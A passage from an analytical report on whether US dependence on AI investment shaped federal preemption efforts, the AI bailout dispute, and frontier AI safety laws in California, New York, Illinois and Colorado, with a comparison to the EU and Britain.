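Both estimates concern the productivity of workers who may use AI over the next decade, so they would not change if hyperscalers stopped building, as long as the tools still spread as expected. Even in its main economic argument for preemption, the industry did not claim that growth depends on AI capital spending.

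### Whether dependence started the campaign

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that Europe was overregulating technology, and he welcomed the shift of attention from AI safety to innovation (Sinha 2025, *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble*). The House passed the moratorium in May. Renaissance Macro's comparison of data centres with consumer spending appeared in August, and Furman's estimate in late September.

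Officials could have noticed the boom before estimates of it were published, and hyperscalers could have told the White House about their plans. But the boom was smaller at first, with technology investment adding less than a quarter as much to growth in 2024 as in the first half of 2025. The argument is more plausible if it is about share prices, because AI stocks had been driving the market since late 2022. Trump and Vance could have been worried about investors' portfolios in January 2025, though the reasons they gave were mostly about innovation and regulatory burdens.

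The industry's account of the debate is also evidence for the other motives. In its May note, CCIA wrote that the argument so far had "focused on innovation and national competitiveness" and presented the federal budget as a neglected consideration. If fear for the existing economy had driven the moratorium, its supporters would presumably have emphasised it more.

Sinha suggests the reverse, that deregulation helped inflate an AI bubble. This is hard to accept as the main explanation, because the hyperscalers' spending had already reached $228 billion in 2024, when Biden's order was still in force. But a promise of light regulation may have encouraged companies to build more. In that case, deregulation and the boom would reinforce each other, and officials could come to depend on investment that their own policy had helped attract.

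### Whether dependence kept it going

The federal government kept trying to block state AI laws after a 99-to-1 defeat that would normally discourage another attempt. Economic dependence on AI spending might explain why, since AI was contributing much more to growth by then and any slowdown would have been more painful.

The second attempt began before the best-known growth estimates existed. Later in July 2025, the same month as the vote, the administration published an AI Action Plan that proposed taking broadband funding away from states with "burdensome" AI laws. This became the main threat in the December order. Trump's November post added a new argument for a policy that was already months old.

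His administration also made little use of that argument afterwards. Its 2026 documents relied mainly on competitiveness and ideology, although AI's net contribution to growth was much larger in early 2026 than at the end of 2025. A January 2026 coalition letter from an ally outside the government, the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity (2026), likewise stressed other concerns, namely global competition, compliance costs and consumer prices. Trump still described AI as driving the economy, however, and his adviser David Sacks warned of a recession.

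Lobbying explains the persistence at least as well. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan in November that technology companies were spending even more on lobbying and that the renewed attempt showed how much they wanted it. Walter was an opponent, but other evidence supports his account. The order's constitutional theory was the one Andreessen Horowitz had published three months earlier. That firm invests in AI companies and does not build data centres, so it had no construction plans to withhold, and any influence it had on the order came through instrumental power.

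The administration's dealings with China weaken the most prominent explanation for the campaign, that it was meant to keep the United States ahead of China. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, the month of the order, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. An administration concerned above all with staying ahead of China would have had good reason to refuse. The decision protected an American company's revenue, which fits the dependence explanation, but the lobbying also fits instrumental power.

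Economic dependence on AI may have made the campaign harder to abandon, but this case cannot show how much. The Trump administration had wanted as few AI rules as possible since its first weeks, so it could hardly become more opposed to them as AI spending grew. In Congress, bargaining moved toward a shorter ban. The May 2025 moratorium would have lasted ten years, while a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have lasted three (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Legislators became more willing to leave power with the states even as the economy became more dependent on AI, probably because a longer ban never had enough votes.

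## The claim that slowing AI would cause a recession, and the bailout dispute

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, put the dependence argument more bluntly than Trump had. On 24 November 2025, six days after the president's "Growth Engine" post, he wrote on X that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth. He continued, "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards."

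Sacks was citing a Wall Street Journal article by Putzier, who wrote more cautiously that AI investment might have contributed up to half of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Putzier also thought a reversal could make a recession more likely, so that part of Sacks's post was hardly controversial.

Sacks may have been thinking of the ban on state AI laws that Republicans were trying to put into the defence bill that week, though he did not mention regulation or any particular law. But a dispute about a possible bailout of AI companies had begun less than three weeks earlier, which led several critics to think he was preparing the public for one.

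### The request for a backstop

On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal event that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal subsidy, she replied that she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to the transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025). She said the guarantee would make borrowing cheaper and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of a purchase that a company can pay for with debt.

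A guarantee like this can let a company borrow much more. If lenders will cover 60% of the price of chips, a company with $4 billion of its own can buy $10 billion of chips. If the government promises to repay the loans when the company can't, lenders might cover 80%, and the same $4 billion would buy $20 billion of chips. But if the company then failed and its chips sold for half their price, the sale would repay only $10 billion of the $16 billion debt, and taxpayers would owe the other $6 billion.

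Friar soon retracted the remark. She wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", which was that government and the private sector both had to play their part. KION, a Californian broadcaster, reported her as saying that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. On 6 November Sacks ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the US had at least five major developers of frontier models and that "if one fails, others will take its place". According to Stocktwits' *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*, he offered easier permits and power generation instead.

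Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, was not reassured. In an 18 November letter to Sacks and another White House official, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she pointed out that OpenAI had written to the White House on 27 October, nine days before Friar spoke. By Warren's account, the company had asked for loan guarantees or grants and for a tax credit to be expanded to cover data centres. She suspected OpenAI of deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy until the government had "no choice but to step in", which would be a form of structural power. She also mentioned AI executives' donations to Trump's new White House ballroom, which would be instrumental power.

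Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez told a House hearing the same day that the bubble could bring "2008-style threats to economic stability", but that Congress should not consider a bailout if it burst. Quartz observed that she and the White House agreed on that point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said the company did not want a bailout. The dispute was about whether anyone would keep to this position in a crisis.

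Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, thought the bailout had already started. In a mid-November Wall Street Journal article quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, they wrote that the government was protecting AI companies "with regulatory changes and public funds". They cited as an example the administration's plan to speed up the adoption of AI by federal agencies and the military. Government contracts are long and often lucrative, which the companies would need if private customers bought less.

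On this view, the government can take over a company's risks without paying it directly. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, similarly worried that state tax breaks for data centres, or contracts in which the government overpays, could amount to a "slow bailout". West and Kak's article came closer to regulation than anything else in the bailout dispute, but the changes in their example concern how the government buys AI and have little to do with frontier safety rules.

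### Whether Sacks contradicted himself

Warren, Ocasio-Cortez and the AI Now researchers all spoke before Sacks's recession post. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, responded to the post the same day in *A tale of two AI capitalisms*. He compared it with Sacks's refusal of a bailout 18 days earlier and concluded that Sacks now seemed to be "laying the groundwork" for one. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a later report by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, grouped the post with Friar's remark as a hint that the industry might seek help. The report argued that people confident in the industry's finances would not talk this way.

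Sacks replied on 25 November that he was "puzzled" by this reading. Jain's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* reports that Sacks had already opposed a bailout and did not think the industry needed one.

Sacks's two positions are consistent. On 6 November he was talking about the failure of one company, whose customers could go to its competitors. On 24 November he was talking about a fall in investment across the whole industry, which competitors could not make up for. But Marcus identified a gap in the argument. If a reversal in investment must be avoided, the government ought to consider whatever would prevent it, including loan guarantees. Sacks never explained why the risk of recession should rule out policies that slow AI but not justify financial support for the industry.

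Some people hoped that the Federal Reserve would rescue the industry instead, by cutting interest rates. Two days after the post, the economist Paul Krugman argued in *Warning* that the Fed could not save the AI industry, based on the experience of the dot-com bubble. He also doubted that it could prevent a wider recession if the boom collapsed. If Krugman is right, Sacks had good reason to fear a reversal, which made it more important for him to explain what would cause one.

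### "Halting the U.S. economy"

Sacks left his White House post in March 2026. On 3 May he wrote on X that AI had produced 75% of first-quarter growth, and concluded that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". The 75% figure is more than double AI's share of growth after subtracting imports.

His own figures don't support this. If technology investment had contributed nothing in that quarter, the economy would still have grown at an annual rate of about 0.5%. An economy that loses most of a year's growth stays about the same size, which is bad for jobs but far from a halt. It would have been more defensible to say that a complete stop to AI development could cause a recession, because investment would then fall rather than just stop growing.

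Sacks also wrote, "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is." He conceded that voters dislike AI but suggested that politicians should support it anyway, because voters care more about growth. This is close to Block's account of why governments protect investment. Sacks was no longer an official, so the post is evidence of what he believed or wanted others to believe, and the administration may have disagreed.

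According to Bove, who cites the Wall Street Journal, Sacks held a meeting with technology executives and lawmakers in his last months in office, at which he called AI a cornerstone of the economy and attacked attempts to slow its development for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth". This is stronger evidence than a public post, but weaker than a private memo would be because he was still trying to persuade lawmakers.

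He did not always use that argument. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he complained about the prospect of 1,200 different state AI laws and said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race." Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, reports that he also criticised Senator Sanders's call for a moratorium on data-centre construction. This was a good occasion to warn of a recession, since a moratorium would directly reduce investment, but he talked mainly about pessimism and foreign competition.

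Free-market beliefs explain Sacks's record at least as well as fear of a recession does. He opposed both costly rules and federal guarantees, which is consistent with wanting the government to stay out of markets. Someone who only wanted to keep AI investment high would have welcomed the guarantees. In the same week as his Davos speech, he also attacked a proposed California tax on billionaires, which has nothing to do with AI. But opposing a bailout carried little political risk while no large AI company was failing and voters disliked the idea. He was also a longtime technology investor, so a personal interest in light regulation is hard to rule out.

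### The missing premise

Most economists would accept that a sudden end to AI investment would hurt the economy, though they disagree about how much. But even if Sacks was right that a recession would follow, this would be a reason to avoid safety rules only if the rules themselves would end the investment or cut it sharply. Neither Sacks nor anyone else in the dispute showed that they would. His critics didn't press him on this because they were arguing about bailouts.

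Sacks warned of a "reversal", of attempts to slow AI and of "stopping progress" as if these were the same, but they would have very different effects on spending. The four hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026 and may spend a trillion in 2027. If a rule halved that increase, they would still spend about $865 billion in 2027, and AI investment would still add to growth, though less than before. The main danger is that share prices already assume the faster increase. Investors who expected a trillion dollars of orders could sell shares in chipmakers in response to the rule, even though orders were still rising.

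The strongest argument for the missing premise starts from uncertainty about regulation. A data centre might cost $10 billion to build and earn $12 billion over its life under light rules, but only $7 billion under strict ones. The company planning it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Congress will pass the strict rules next year.

| | Light rules (80%) | Strict rules (20%) | Expected gain |
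|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | gain of $2 billion | loss of $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Wait, then decide | gain of $2 billion | doesn't build | $1.6 billion |

The company does better by waiting, even though the project is profitable on average and the strict law will probably never pass. If many companies waited for this reason at once, a bill that eventually failed could still cause a slump in construction.

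Delay could do similar damage even when everyone knows the rules. If an audit delays a model by six months, the developer earns less from it and may rent less computing capacity. A hyperscaler that built its data centres out of profits would earn less. A smaller firm might have borrowed $8 billion at 8% to build one, and owe $640 million a year in interest. If it normally earned $900 million after running costs, a drop of a third would leave it $40 million short. Lenders might then charge other data-centre firms higher interest, and some of those firms would cancel projects, so the rule would cost the firms that built for the developer far more than it cost the developer itself.

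This argument is reasonable for a pause, or for a licence that regulators could withhold indefinitely, but it is much weaker for most frontier safety rules. A duty to publish a safety plan doesn't turn a $2 billion gain into a $3 billion loss. Even if the rules cost each developer $100 million a year, which is a deliberately high assumption, five developers would pay $500 million, or 0.07% of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. In the example, waiting saves an expected $0.6 billion, so a company that would lose more than that to its competitors in the meantime should build at once. Many companies are probably in that position, since customers are already asking for more computing capacity than Microsoft can supply.

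Audits fall in between. They could delay a release, but lawmakers can limit the delay by setting a deadline for the auditor or letting the developer release the model during the audit. Fear of a safety law's economic effects is therefore a good reason to argue about its deadlines and enforcement powers, but a poor reason to have no law.

### How too little regulation could end the boom

A serious AI accident could also end the boom. If someone used a model to help shut down a power grid, customers might stop using similar models, insurers might refuse to cover them, and Congress might take only a week to pass the kind of pause that Sacks feared.

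On purely economic grounds, a safety rule is worth having if

(a − q) × L > c

where a is the amount by which the rule lowers the yearly chance that an accident ends the boom, q is the chance that the rule itself ends it, L is the cost of a crash and c is the yearly cost of compliance. Fitch's crash scenario, which lowers growth by 2.7 percentage points, would cost about $840 billion in a year. If compliance costs $500 million and the rule poses no danger to the boom, it pays for itself by preventing one crash in about 1,700 years. Compliance costs therefore hardly matter, and the answer depends almost entirely on whether a is larger than q.

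Nobody has measured either number. People who doubt that safety plans prevent accidents will estimate that a is close to zero, and people who expect investors to panic at any regulation will estimate that q is large. An accident might also do less harm than this calculation assumes, because investors could treat it as one company's failure and move their money to its rivals. But Sacks considered only the danger from slowing AI, and his argument that "we can't afford to go backwards" is just as good an argument for preventing accidents.

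Weak financial regulation is a separate danger, and the evidence for it is firmer. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) argues that opaque debt, circular investment and government subsidies make a crash both more likely and more damaging. Technology companies have kept at least $120 billion of data-centre debt off their books by having separate legal entities borrow it. Much of the money comes from non-bank lenders, which disclose little and raise it from pension funds and insurers. Regulators and the public may therefore learn about losses late.

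In circular investment, a supplier buys a stake in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Nvidia, for example, invests in OpenAI, which uses Nvidia's chips. The supplier's sales then look stronger than they would with independent demand alone. If OpenAI got into trouble, its suppliers would lose a customer and part of the value of their stakes. This weakens Sacks's assurance that other developers would take a failed developer's place, because the same suppliers also own shares in many of those developers.

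Subsidies add to the danger by encouraging companies to build more than their customers will pay for. About forty states offer them for data centres. In 2025, before the government refused Friar a backstop, Trump issued an executive order that encouraged federal agencies to support data centres financially. It listed loan guarantees, which are similar to a backstop, as one option.

Ramzanali wants Congress to require disclosure of all data-centre financing and to ban circular investment if it contributes to a crash. Warren made a similar case in an April 2026 speech, accusing AI companies of "quietly lining up for a handout" instead of borrowing less (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Neither proposal would make a model safer, since a developer could disclose every loan and still release a dangerous system.

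Financial rules would probably reduce AI investment more than a safety plan would, at least at first, because some projects depend on financing the rules would restrict. Ramzanali expects that suppliers would pay shareholders the profits they now invest in their customers, and that shareholders would reinvest some of this money in AI but spread it more widely. Some would go elsewhere, so the boom would be smaller but less likely to cause lenders to fail when it ended. Officials might accept that tradeoff if they feared a recession over the next ten years, but would probably refuse it if they feared one before the next election.

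## State safety laws in California, New York, Illinois and Colorado

In September 2025 California became the first state to enact a frontier safety law, SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, and the state pays for schools and health care partly with income tax on technology shares. If fear of losing the AI boom makes governments avoid safety rules, California's should be among the weakest in the country. Colorado, which has far less to lose, weakened its AI law eight months after SB 53 was enacted.

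California's economic exposure to AI did not prevent the state from passing a safety law, but it may have influenced what the law contains. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much tougher bill a year before he signed SB 53, and legislators removed many of SB 53's provisions before it reached him.

### California's income from AI shares

Technology companies pay many employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promised shares delivered in instalments. California taxes each instalment as ordinary pay, at that day's share price. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, estimated in December 2025 that this tax brings in roughly $10 billion a year, or about 10% of the income tax that employers withhold from pay. That is about 4.5% of the $223 billion in general revenue the office expected for 2025–26. The estimate depends on assumptions about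 how many of the companies' employees live in California. If technology shares halved in price, the state would lose about 2% of its general revenue through this tax, even if nobody lost a job. Revenue from capital gains taxes would also fall, probably by a larger percentage.

The office has repeatedly raised its revenue forecasts while warning that the money may not last. In *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025), it reported that income tax was growing at double-digit rates, although the state had added no jobs that year and sales of taxable goods were flat. It attributed this growth to enthusiasm about AI and raised its estimate of revenue over three budget years by $11.1 billion, but said it was "not safe to bet" on the boom. By May 2026, its running commentary *California Economy and Taxes* (2026) put revenue $25 billion above the governor's January forecast, almost entirely because of AI and the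 stock market. The *May Revision*, the governor's update from the California Department of Finance, raised the forecast by $16.5 billion and gave a spike in capital gains as the main cause. These increases start from different forecasts, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

California's constitution sent $10.4 billion of the $11.1 billion windfall to schools, reserves and debt payments, which left Newsom little to spend freely. The deficit still grew because other costs rose. Newsom nevertheless came to rely on the boom. His January 2026 budget raised expected revenue by $42 billion from the previous June and assumed that the recent gains would continue, as the office noted in its *2026-27 Budget Overview* (2026). The budget he signed in June used AI revenue to delay major cuts to health care, especially for undocumented immigrants, according to CalMatters' *Becerra faces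 a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026).

In *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), published on 18 November, the Legislative Analyst's Office said the boom appeared to be a "speculative bubble". It forecast a deficit of $2 billion for 2027–28, but the Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California if stock market* (2026) reported that the shortfall would exceed $15 billion in each later year. A crash in 2027 would double those shortfalls to more than $30 billion. Closing even the smaller gap would be like cancelling every voluntary expansion of services since 2019, apart from education.

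Given these figures, a governor has good reason to worry about share prices but much less reason to worry about a few developers leaving the state. If a safety law drove away 1,000 engineers who each earned $1 million and paid 10% of it in state tax, the state would lose $100 million a year, or about 0.04% of its general revenue. A California law would seriously damage the budget only if it made investors sell technology shares in general.

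### The bill Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety protocol before training began and the ability to shut the whole system down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to hire an independent auditor. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers intended to train such a model.

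The penalty for causing harm could be 10% of the computing bill for training the model for a first offence, and 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, that would be $50 million and $150 million. The release ban mattered more to investors, because it could leave a developer with nothing to sell after spending $500 million.

Wiener had already weakened the bill in August 2024 by dropping a proposed new agency and criminal penalties for perjury, but most of the industry was still dissatisfied. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", as Linklaters' *A delicate balance* reports. Other critics, including former House Speaker Nancy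 Pelosi, said it would "kill California tech", and opponents warned that it would discourage developers from investing in large models (ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*). These economic arguments concern the state's technology industry rather than its budget.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but he did not mention tax revenue or economic growth. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

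Newsom's later decisions make it hard to accept this as the main reason. He signed SB 53 even though it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. He may have changed his mind about thresholds after the expert report he commissioned, but the clearest difference between the two bills is how much they required of developers.

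California's budget already depended heavily on technology companies when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In November 2023, the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that stock pay at technology companies accounted for 6% of the state's income tax withholding. In the first half of 2024, four companies alone accounted for almost 10%, according to Industry Insider. The veto is consistent with the argument that economic dependence discourages regulation, but a governor without budget worries might also have vetoed the bill after the same lobbying.

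### What SB 53 lost before it passed

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, to lead a working group on frontier models. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it. According to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by July the bill required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, replacing the previous requirement that they be able to do so. Legislators made larger cuts to the bill over the next two months.

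| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | none | $100 million | $500 million for the main duties |
| Independent audits | required | required from 2030 | not required |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | yes | no | no |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |

The law that Newsom signed requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers who work on these risks. Unlike SB 1047, the law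 does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Assembly passed it 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

According to the committee's analysis, legislators made the cuts "to address opposition concerns". Besides removing audits and reducing the penalties, they removed whistleblower protections for contractors and stopped cities from passing their own frontier AI rules. They also allowed developers to send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state in confidence, instead of publishing them. Developers would have to report theft of a model or tampering with it only if someone was injured or killed.

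Legislators also specified that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. Without this exemption, an embarrassing news story could have qualified as a catastrophe, because a company worth $3 trillion loses about $1 billion in value when its shares fall by 0.03%.

Neither the governor nor the legislature has published a full account of how the other cuts came about. Wiener's spokesman said the cuts followed discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. When the newspaper asked who had made particular changes and why, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions". Trade groups such as TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported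 it.

Most of the provisions that were cut would have had little effect on investment. Audits starting in 2030 would have cost a developer little compared with its spending on computing, and the companies in President Trump's voluntary accord later agreed to hire an external auditor. Protecting contractors who report dangers costs almost nothing. But auditors and whistleblowers can produce evidence for lawsuits and bad publicity, which gives companies other reasons to dislike them. The cuts of 2025 therefore look more like the result of lobbying than of fear of harming the investment boom.

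The difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 fits the dependence argument better. SB 1047 would have allowed the state to stop a release, fine a developer in proportion to its computing costs, and regulate companies that rent out computing clusters. Each of these powers could have affected how much companies were willing to build, and SB 53 includes none of them.

Legislators did discuss the economy. At a hearing on 11 September, Diane Dixon, a Republican from Newport Beach, asked Wiener how the state could know it would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that safety and innovation "are not mutually exclusive". He said an accident would provoke a strong reaction and might squelch innovation more than his "very light touch" bill would.

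*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) again left out tax revenue. Newsom wrote about balancing innovation with public safety and about California's opportunity to provide a blueprint for other governments. The accompanying press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), focused more openly on the economy. Its section on "California's AI dominance" lists the state's share of AI job postings and venture capital and its three companies that had passed $3 trillion in value. Newsom presented the industry's success as proof that the state could regulate and still prosper. An official who seriously feared for that success would probably have avoided drawing attention to the new law, unless he was confident that it would not harm the industry.

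OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that follow federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. SB 53 partly meets this request by allowing the state to accept equivalent federal rules for incident reports, a provision Newsom mentioned in his message. The request had nothing to do with growth, and avoiding duplicate paperwork is a reasonable aim whether or not a state depends on AI.

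### California returns to audits

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The governor's office called these the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI, according to KION. As both outlets describe them, the laws regulate audits and auditors but do not require developers to hire an auditor. They could make a later audit requirement much easier to pass, since the state would already have a list of qualified auditors.

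When Newsom signed these bills, the state depended more on AI revenue than it had a year earlier. His statement referred to "responsible innovation" but said that the technology's potential consequences demanded "sustained action from every level of government" (quoted in MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney cited that week's warnings about powerful AI systems and said that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

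Newsom is a rare case of an official who made several decisions about AI safety while his government grew more dependent on AI. He vetoed a demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, signed a light one in 2025 and added to it in 2026. If economic dependence discourages regulation, he should have become more reluctant to regulate. Rising concern about the models may have outweighed his worry about revenue, or the later bills may have required so little that he had no reason to worry. He never had to decide on another bill as demanding as SB 1047.

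### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. That version was stronger than SB 53. It would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including those that only increased the risk of serious harm. Repeat offences would have carried fines of up to $30 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press. State officials would also have been able to read most of what companies blacked out in their published safety plans.

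Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments reduced the largest fine to $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Hochul presented the result as a common standard for the two states. New York has fewer leading developers than California, but it taxes Wall Street's pay and bonuses, so a market crash would badly hurt its budget. The amendments are consistent with a fear of how investors would react, but they also gave developers the uniform rules they had asked for.

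The amendments also make New York less useful as evidence. If Hochul largely copied California's standard, the two laws are closer to one decision than to two, and we can learn little from their similarity about how exposure affects legislators.

Illinois's SB 315 includes the annual audits that California removed from its own law. No leading developer has its headquarters in Illinois, and the state taxes all personal income at a single rate, so it depends less than California on a small number of very high earners. This fits the prediction that less exposed states will regulate more. Audits also apply to the same few companies whichever state requires them. If an Illinois audit frightened investors, most of the lost tax revenue would be California's, while people in Illinois would share the safety benefit. This also makes it harder to explain California's decision as an attempt to protect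 its budget, because other states could still require audits.

Colorado, by contrast, postponed its 2024 AI Act and then replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026. The original act was aimed at discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and it covered the businesses that use such software as well as those that develop it. Governor Jared Polis signed it but worried publicly that it would hold back innovation. xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it in court when legislators replaced it. Colorado has no AI industry on the scale of California's, so fear of losing an existing boom is a poor explanation for the change. The lawsuit and opposition from ordinary employers are better explanations, though officials may also have hoped to attract technology companies.

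Colorado's retreat is only weak evidence against the dependence argument, because its law was not a frontier safety law. Banks and hospitals that used hiring software had more reason to lobby against it than against a rule for five developers. Still, a state can evidently retreat from AI regulation without having much AI investment to protect.

### Why the most exposed state acted first

California's early regulation of AI is evidence against a strong version of the dependence argument, in which officials who depend on an industry never regulate it. The legislators who passed SB 53 by large majorities had as much at stake as any in the country, and they could not have been sure how investors would react.

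The companies that made California economically dependent on AI also gave it expertise. The leaders of Newsom's working group came from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, and Anthropic gave technical help with SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, which Wiener represents. Legislators in a state without such people might not have thought of a frontier safety law, even if they were free to pass one. Lobbying was also unusually heavy in California, where 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to SB 1047. Economic dependence, expertise and lobbying all increase with the number of developers in a state, so a comparison of four states can't separate their effects.

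The drafting record is consistent with a modest version of the dependence argument, in which California could regulate as long as the law did not threaten investment. This would explain why Newsom rejected a power to block releases and accepted a duty to publish plans. But the record contains no memo or message in which an official rejected a provision because of tax revenue or share prices. It does contain a committee's statement that legislators weakened SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, which is direct evidence that lobbying contributed to the 2025 cuts. The role of economic dependence in those cuts is still an inference.

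The governors' behavior is another reason to take the inference seriously. Newsom vetoed a bill in California, Hochul insisted on weakening New York's, and Polis had doubts about the Colorado act he signed. A governor proposes the state budget and takes much of the blame when the economy declines, so supporting a safety bill is politically riskier for a governor than for an individual legislator. Governors may also want to run for national office, which requires donors. Newsom has long been mentioned as a possible presidential candidate, so his caution in 2024 could have come from concern about the state's economy or about donors.

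## The European Union and Britain, which delayed rules without the same dependence

The European Union and Britain have much smaller AI investment booms than the United States, yet both delayed AI rules. The EU gave companies an extra sixteen months to comply with its rules for hiring software and similar systems. Britain's government promised a bill on frontier AI in July 2024 but had not introduced one by the end of November 2026. These delays suggest that governments can hesitate for reasons other than dependence on AI spending.

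### How much smaller the booms are

Spending on data-centre construction, computing hardware and networking equipment for AI was about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated the hardware part by counting computer purchases above their 2015–2022 trend as AI spending.

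Europe has no equally good figure. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) notes that more detailed investment data exist for the United States and Australia. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) cannot separate data centres from other investment in its surveys. It published an experimental estimate for all digital infrastructure, including broadband and mobile networks, but advised using it with caution. Reuters' *UK data centre spend to soar to £10 billion a year* (2025) gives a narrower figure from Barbour ABI, a construction-data firm. The nearest equivalent for the EU is a target of €40 billion a year for AI, which two European investment initiatives aim to raise. *Is Europe being left behind in the AI boom?*, which relays research by the consultancy Capital Economics, calls those commitments largely aspirational.

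| | What the figure covers | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States, early 2026 | AI data centres, hardware and networks | 0.8% |
| United States, early 2026 | all computing infrastructure | 1.5% |
| EU, yearly target | two AI investment initiatives | 0.2% |
| Britain, 2025 | new data centres, £2.38 billion (forecast) | 0.08% |
| Britain, 2025 | all digital infrastructure, £11.2 billion | 0.4% |

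The British percentages assume a GDP of about £3 trillion. Barbour ABI's figure may leave out servers. If it does, and servers cost nearly twice as much as buildings, as they do at Alphabet, total British spending would be about £6.8 billion, or 0.2% of GDP, still only a quarter of the American share.

The difference in growth is larger. Barbour ABI expected British data-centre spending to rise by £0.63 billion in 2025, or 0.02% of GDP. In the US, AI investment has added 0.4 to 0.7 of a percentage point a year to growth after subtracting imports. On the ONS measure, British investment in digital infrastructure fell by 4% in 2025. Capital Economics' *Europe being left behind in the AI boom* describes the boost to European investment as "negligible". Oxford Economics' *No US-style AI investment boom to drive EU growth* (2026) expected the sector to add little to EU growth in the near term,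 because it was too small and imported much of its equipment.

But Europe has invested in other digital technology. *From bricks to clicks*, a study for the European Central Bank by Andersson, Colombo and colleagues (2026), estimated that digital investment in the euro area grew by just over 60% between 2014 and 2025. A similar American measure more than doubled. Most of the European money went into software, databases and research, and only a small part went into data-centre construction.

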